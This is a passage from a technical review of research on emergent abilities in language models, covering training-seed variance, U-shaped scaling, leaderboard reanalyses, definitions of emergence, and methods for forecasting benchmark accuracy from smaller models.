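To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues used two open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 resets for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger model.

| MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy of the 0.5B models |
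|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

With the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or above, so the larger model learned reliably from data on which the smaller models' results had split. The clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Loss also showed clusters among weak models that accuracy had not shown. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the same runs had one smooth peak.

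These clusters are weak evidence of what the models know, though. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% is failing to give valid answers. The models in the better cluster had learned the answer format, but some of them may still have been guessing. The usual multiple-choice procedure rules out invalid answers, so the flat part of a published MMLU curve is at 25%, and this experiment doesn't explain why models start to score higher than that.

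In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one, and the test showed which rule each model had learned. Most of the 80 runs with six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Average accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% when the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%. The chance of success can therefore change abruptly, at least when the training data changes.

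Nobody has trained GPT-3 or LaMDA hundreds of times, so we can't tell how much luck in training contributed to the BIG-Bench curves. Luck matters most at sizes where success and failure are both reasonably likely. If one model had a 1% chance of success and the next size up, perhaps ten times larger, had a 99% chance, almost every repeat would show the same jump. Luck should also produce reversals, in which a larger model fails at something a smaller one could do. The 67 emergent tasks are a poor place to look for reversals, because annotators chose them for having scores that stayed low and then rose. It would be better to look at the results for LaMDA's thirteen sizes on all 210 tasks.

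### Questions sorted by difficulty

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 open models from families such as Llama, Pythia, OPT and Qwen on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, all in multiple-choice form. The BIG-Bench tasks were Persian question answering, arithmetic, Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogical similarity.

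They scored each question with what they call the Target-Conditioned Brier Score. The score is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1. It ranges from −1 to 0, and higher is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores −0.56. Unlike the full Brier score, this score ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

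With this continuous score, Persian question answering improved smoothly as training compute increased, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past a threshold. Wu and Lo estimated the thresholds by eye at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for the Persian task.

They then ranked the questions by the average score of the models below that point and divided them into ten equal groups. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, it got better, then worse, then better again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The sharp rise began at about the point where the easy questions started improving again.

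For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn something that misleads them. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from and to, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18 and the option that would be right without "doesn't" a probability of 0.29. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to "double descent", a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They draw both explanations by analogy with earlier work and don't test either explanation.

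The sorting could have produced much of the pattern by itself, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same small models whose scores they then plotted. Suppose three models perform at chance on a set of four-option questions. The small and large models give every option a probability of 0.25. The medium model gives 0.70 to an option picked at random and 0.10 to each of the others. Sorting by average score puts the questions where the medium model happened to give 0.70 to the correct option into the "easy" group. The table shows the average probability of the correct option.

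| Model | "Easy" quarter | "Hard" three quarters | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The easy group goes up and down and the hard group goes down and up, though no model has learned or forgotten anything.

In some of Wu and Lo's own examples, the middle-sized model may simply have been the most confident guesser. On an easy question about what people make from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. On a hard question about reflected light, they gave the correct option 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18. Across the twelve example questions, the 160-million model gave one option a probability as high as 0.82, while the 1-billion model never went above 0.37.

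Independent guessing can't fully explain why small models got almost none of the hardest questions right when Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with accuracy. Thirty models guessing independently would still get about 11% of the hardest tenth right, so the models must often have chosen the same wrong option. Misleading questions or a shared preference for certain answer letters could cause this. Measuring difficulty with one set of models, plotting another set and shuffling the order of the options would help distinguish these explanations.

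Other checks in the appendices give mixed support. Wu and Lo found no such pattern on three tasks that improve steadily. This fits their account, but it also fits the sorting explanation, since small models on those tasks aren't just guessing. When they used the raw probability of the correct option without rescaling, no group got worse with scale on arithmetic or the Persian task. For Hindu knowledge and conceptual combinations, their text describes the opposite pattern, with easy questions getting worse first, though this may be a slip. They acknowledge their explanation may not cover every emergent task.

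### Thousands of leaderboard models

Another way to get more data points is to collect existing scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site, ran the same tests on models from many developers. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, collected its results for 1,186 models with from 10 million to 180 billion parameters. They argue that earlier claims about emergence rest on too few models to represent language models in general.

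In a 2025 study that Berti and colleagues describe, Sun and Wang extended this work with a second set of 4,569 models tested on six harder benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. For each benchmark, they fitted a smooth curve of score against parameter count, adjusting for each model's architecture. None of the twelve curves had a sharp transition. Many were U-shaped or wavy, and the gains levelled off or became erratic beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. They call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

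Mixing model families would blur a jump, however. Suppose three families each jump from 25% to 75%, but at different sizes.

| Parameters | Family A | Family B | Family C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7B | 75% | 25% | 25% | 42% |
| 30B | 75% | 75% | 25% | 58% |
| 70B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average rises steadily even though no single family's score does. If the adjustment for architecture only shifts a family's curve up or down, as is common in this kind of statistical model, it can't align jumps that occur at different model sizes. The overall BIG-Bench Hard score also averages across many tasks, which may jump at different points.

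The statistical method fits smooth curves, which makes a sharp transition even harder to find. A sudden rise in the data could appear only as a steep stretch of the curve, so continuous fitted curves are not evidence that the abilities themselves are continuous.

The totals also overstate the number of independent models. In the first set, 63% of the models were fine-tuned and another 15% were instruction-tuned, meaning they were existing models trained further. More than half had the Llama architecture. Many entries must therefore be variants of the same few base models, and a hundred variants of one 7-billion-parameter model add little evidence about what happens between 7 and 70 billion. Only about 2% of the set had between 35 and 80 billion parameters.

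Wu and Lo also mixed model families, but they saw a sharp rise on MMLU, where Sun and Wang found none. The horizontal axis may explain the difference, since Wu and Lo plotted training computation instead of parameter count. Models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on, so plotting by parameter count alone puts strong and weak models at the same horizontal position. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU would be hard to see on such a plot.

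The leaderboard results are evidence against a jump at the same parameter count in every model family, but Wei and colleagues did not claim there was one. Testing their claim would require examining each family separately, at many sizes and preferably with several runs at each size.

### Looking for a mechanism

All of these studies judge models by their scores. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that no score curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence by itself. They follow physicists and complexity scientists in calling a property emergent when a system organises itself so that a few large-scale variables predict its behaviour and the small-scale details no longer matter. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules.

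Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. It typically involves at least some of five features:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly at a critical point, as in a phase transition;
- the system uses a compressed internal representation;
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- abilities learned on one task carry over to others.

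Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which simple parts such as molecules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models are the second kind. Training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of human text, so an impressive ability might come straight from the text, much as a program's abilities come from its programmer. A program may also start working only when someone adds the last missing piece, but nobody would call that jump in performance emergent.

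They also question Wei and colleagues' comparison with phase transitions. Water freezes when a single quantity, its temperature, falls. A language model's scale involves billions of interacting parameters and a vast amount of text, and it isn't clear that models on either side of a jump are in different internal states.

Evidence of such a difference would have to come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Berti and colleagues turn the argument into three questions: does a simple internal circuit track the ability, does changing the circuit change the behaviour, and does the circuit predict the behaviour without reference to the rest of the weights?

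For addition, a researcher might look for an internal signal that represents the carry from each column. The signal should be present in models that can add and absent, or unused, in smaller ones that can't. Switching it on should raise the next digit by one. The signal and the two digits in a column should also be enough to predict the model's answer for that column. *Modular Arithmetic* found digit-by-digit processing in newer models, which is a start, but finding out what changes at a jump requires models from both sides of it.

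Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT a partial case. Researchers trained this small network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Later work suggested that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb than to a compact model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves. The experiment didn't vary the network's size, so it doesn't bear directly on jumps with scale. They find a better candidate in a study where test loss fell suddenly just as a new internal structure for syntax appeared.

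This standard is much stricter than the 2022 definition. A sudden gain matters to someone trying to predict whether the next model will be able to do a dangerous task, even if the gain involves no internal reorganisation. Still, the argument is right about a gap in the evidence, because changing the metric can't show whether models on either side of a jump work differently inside.

At some sizes, some of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained can add longer numbers, while others with the same architecture and training data can't. A researcher could search the successful models for a mechanism that the failed ones lack, then disable it and see whether the ability disappears.

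## Whether smooth scores predict exact-match results in advance

The 2022 claim was that abilities appear suddenly and that nobody can predict when. Most of the re-scoring addresses the first part. A curve that looks smooth after researchers have tested every model may still have been of little use for forecasting beforehand. Wei and colleagues had a continuous score in 2022, the cross-entropy loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, but they write that it did not let them predict the scale at which the abilities emerge. One reason may be the elbow in the loss on the written tasks, which a line fitted to the small models would miss.

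"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also uses "unpredictable" in a broader sense. Few-shot tasks are not an explicit part of training, so nobody has a full list of what a model might be able to do. Better metrics can't help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test, and later forecasting work covers only tasks that somebody has already written down.

### Two steps, and how errors grow

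To forecast the accuracy of a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher can first predict a continuous score from scale and then convert that score into accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, write the two steps as

loss(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − m))) + b

Here C is the training computation, and the other letters are constants fitted to smaller models. The first curve falls towards a floor, E. The second is an S-curve that is steepest where the loss equals m.

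For an answer of L tokens, p^L can replace the S-curve as the predictor of exact-match accuracy, where p is the probability of getting each token right. If the forecast for p is 0.85 but the planned model reaches 0.90, the predicted exact-match accuracy will be too low.

| Tokens in the answer | Exact match at p = 0.90 | Forecast, using p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 59% | 44% |
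| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |

A small percentage error in per-token accuracy p becomes roughly L times as large in exact match for an answer of L tokens. Nobody would notice this on the flat part of the curve, where forecasting p as 0.25 instead of 0.30 for a five-token answer changes the predicted exact match from 0.2% to 0.1%. A method can therefore look excellent on small models and fail once the score starts to rise.

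Errors in the predicted *scale* can be larger still. Suppose a model family has a loss of 1.2 per token at 1 billion parameters, and the answers are five tokens long. If the loss falls with an exponent of −0.5, exact match reaches 50% at about 75 billion parameters. A researcher who estimated the exponent as −0.4 would predict about 220 billion.

Fitting the S-curve in the second step requires some models whose accuracy has already begun to rise. For example, two equally steep curves (with k at −10) could both run from 25% to 100%, the first with its midpoint at a loss of 1.5 and the second at 1.0. For every model with a loss above 2.0, both give an accuracy between 25% and 25.5%. At a loss of 1.5, the first gives 62.5% and the second still gives 25.5%. A researcher can't tell from the small models' results which curve is right, however precisely the first step predicts the loss.

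The formula p^L avoids this problem because its shape is known beforehand, but it has to hold for the task. A mixture of easy and hard questions is enough to make it inaccurate. If p is 1.0 for half the questions and 0.8 for the other half, the average is 0.90, and the formula predicts 59% exact match on five-token answers. The actual rate is 66%.

### Forecasting rare successes

Hu and colleagues avoid much of the conversion from smooth scores to exact-match results by measuring the success rate itself. Their method, PassUntil, samples a model repeatedly to detect success rates far too low for an ordinary test to measure. In each of two series of models trained on different data, they fitted curves to the results of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

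They tried one curve for the whole test, then a separate curve for each question to account for differences in difficulty. For questions too hard for the small models, they applied the two-step forecast to each question, predicting the loss on the correct answer and then converting it into a success rate using the relationship found on easier questions. HumanEval, in the table, is a test of writing short programs.

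| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the question-by-question forecast missed the actual rate by only 0.05% of its value. This was the best of the eight forecasts; the other seven missed by between 2% and 21%. On the film task, the only one of the three tests on the list of emergent abilities, using separate curves made the forecast worse, leaving it 19% too high. Still, forecasting 0.31% for an actual rate of 0.26% is an achievement, because most tests would have recorded a zero.

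However, Hu and colleagues forecast only a short way ahead, to a model with 1.6 times the parameters of the largest one used to fit the curves. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and the largest fitted model used about 39% of the target's computation. Every success rate they forecast was 6% or lower, so the test doesn't show whether the curves would stay accurate where success rates rise steeply.

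They also did not forecast the "unnatural in-context learning" tasks on which progress sped up with model size, but fitted curves to them afterwards. They warn that a curve based on early progress could fail if a stronger mechanism takes over in larger models. OpenAI had made a bolder claim for GPT-4. According to Hu and colleagues, it reported predicting the model's task performance with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but did not disclose its method and conceded that some abilities could still not be predicted.

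### Predicting BIG-Bench scores from other scores

A forecaster can also skip the continuous score and predict from past results. The neural network that Ye and colleagues trained on BIG-Bench records explained over 95% of the variation in randomly withheld scores. In that test, however, the training data often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples in the prompt.

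Ye and colleagues made the test harder in stages. When they withheld all of a model family's results on a task, the share of variation explained fell to 89%. When they withheld groups of tasks for groups of families, it fell to 86%. Withholding the largest model in a family, which is closest to what a developer needs to predict, reduced accuracy much more.

| Withheld model | Variation explained | Typical error |
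|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 | 70% | 13 points |
| Largest PaLM | 15% | 27 points |

Predicting the same average score for every task would explain 0% of the variation, so the network predicted the largest PaLM's scores poorly. PaLM is hard to predict because the network has only two smaller sizes to learn from, but most of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks first emerged in that family. The share of variation explained rose to 82% for GPT-3 and 57% for PaLM when the researchers used a tenth of the withheld scores to choose the version of the network, but they were then no longer forecasting an untested model.

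Even the 95% figure overstates how well the network captures changes in score with model size, because a baseline that uses only how easy each task is and how good each model is overall explains 71% of the variation. In that baseline, every task improves by the same amount from one model to the next, so it can't represent a jump on one particular task.

Ye and colleagues also found that the performance of larger models was harder to predict than that of smaller ones. The network's errors were often overestimates, and in several cases it predicted emergent abilities that never appeared. The researchers examined the curves of the five least predictable tasks and agreed that they were surprising, but left the question of what the tasks have in common to later work.

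### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast for a different reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model will give the right option a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. The forecaster therefore also needs to predict how the remaining probability will be split among the wrong options.

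Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute, and repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns log-likelihood into accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options. Switching from the rescaled probability to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

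The Brier score has no threshold, but it still depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options, so it does not restore what the rescaling loses. This limits the remedy in the 2023 paper, which shares several authors with this one, because a continuous metric can remove the appearance of a jump without making the result easier to predict.

The last drop, from probability to accuracy, is partly an effect of using rank correlation. Accuracy on one question is either 0 or 1. Even if every model below some size gets the question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the rank correlation with computation can't exceed 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls within the middle half of the models. The earlier drop from 90% to 40% is better evidence for the explanation because both scores are continuous, which avoids this problem.

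Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among wrong options don't cancel out over a whole test, because a shift matters only when a wrong option has enough probability to compete with the right one. This gives reason to expect errors in the average, though test averages can still be much steadier than results on single questions. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they didn't try it. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, which is encouraging, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

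### Choosing training data with very small models

Developers often need to predict only which of two collections of training text will produce the better model, which is easier than predicting a future model's exact score. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections, with three random seeds. They then measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which collection in a pair would give the 1-billion-parameter models higher accuracy. Random guessing would be right half the time.

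Ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of pairs right, using roughly 2% of the target's computation. Eight forecasting methods based on fitted curves, including versions of the two-step forecast, were no more efficient than this ranking, even though the curves can predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size.

Continuous scores helped a great deal on some tests. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer to predict more than 80% of the winners on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible continuations) and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. This took 0.01% of the target's computation, which corresponds to a model of about 10 million parameters in this setup.

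The programming results bear most directly on exact match, because small models' accuracy on those tests was too low to rank anything. Scoring the small models on probability instead raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%, with ordinary accuracy still the target for the large models. The same change had no effect on two maths benchmarks, where the share rose above 80% only when the large models were scored on probability too. On those benchmarks, small models' smooth scores predicted large models' smooth scores, but not how many problems the large models would solve.

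Some multiple-choice tests were also hard to predict. For SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, this was true at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decisions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the target models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues attribute part of the difference between tests to noise, because a ranking is reliable only when the collections differ by more than repeated runs on the same collection do.

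The comparison of metrics fits the wrong-option explanation fairly well. On five tasks, raw probabilities, which involve no comparison with the wrong options, were the best predictors for small models. For models close to the target size, scores that penalise the wrong options tended to predict better, as expected when the target is accuracy.

### Proxy metrics

Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to forecast emergent abilities from simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate with them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) keep the original task but change what they measure. They give a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record how well the model being tested predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step well when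 given the earlier ones.

Patel and colleagues combine ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for a total of 80 proxy metrics. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. With extra weight on common tokens, this measure ranked Magnusson and colleagues' 25 text collections with more than 85% of decisions correct, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy to do as well. The comparison somewhat favors the proxy, since it was the best of 80 and Patel and colleagues say they selected among the metrics after the fact.

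They also tried to predict accuracy itself. They fitted curves to results from versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, saved during its first 80,000 training steps, and checked the predictions at 1.4 million steps. The early versions had used at most about 6% of the computation used by that point. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on web text | Computation |
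|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy's average error is less than half that of either alternative, and it has no misses as large as their worst. But it was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, but the results on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA don't seem to support that. Each figure also comes from a single endpoint of a single training run, so the near-perfect forecasts, including the proxy's on MMLU, may be partly luck. Magnusson and colleagues found that their largest models' scores could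 vary by 2 points between runs that differed only in the random seed.

The experiment also seems to test mainly the second step of a forecast, from a continuous score to accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested the first step separately, on six harder reasoning benchmarks. They extrapolated the proxies to about four times the computation, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. Both tests follow one model through training. Predicting an emergent ability in the 2022 sense would require the same curves to hold across model sizes, and Patel and colleagues say they don't know whether the curves do.

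They had reason to look for a better predictor, since a 2025 study they cite, by Lourie and colleagues, found that only a minority of fitted curves for task performance extrapolate reliably. But their choice of benchmarks matters too. On HellaSwag, all three of their predictors closely fitted the early versions of the model, so accuracy had begun to change before the forecast started. On a task where the early versions were all at chance, there would be no change to fit.
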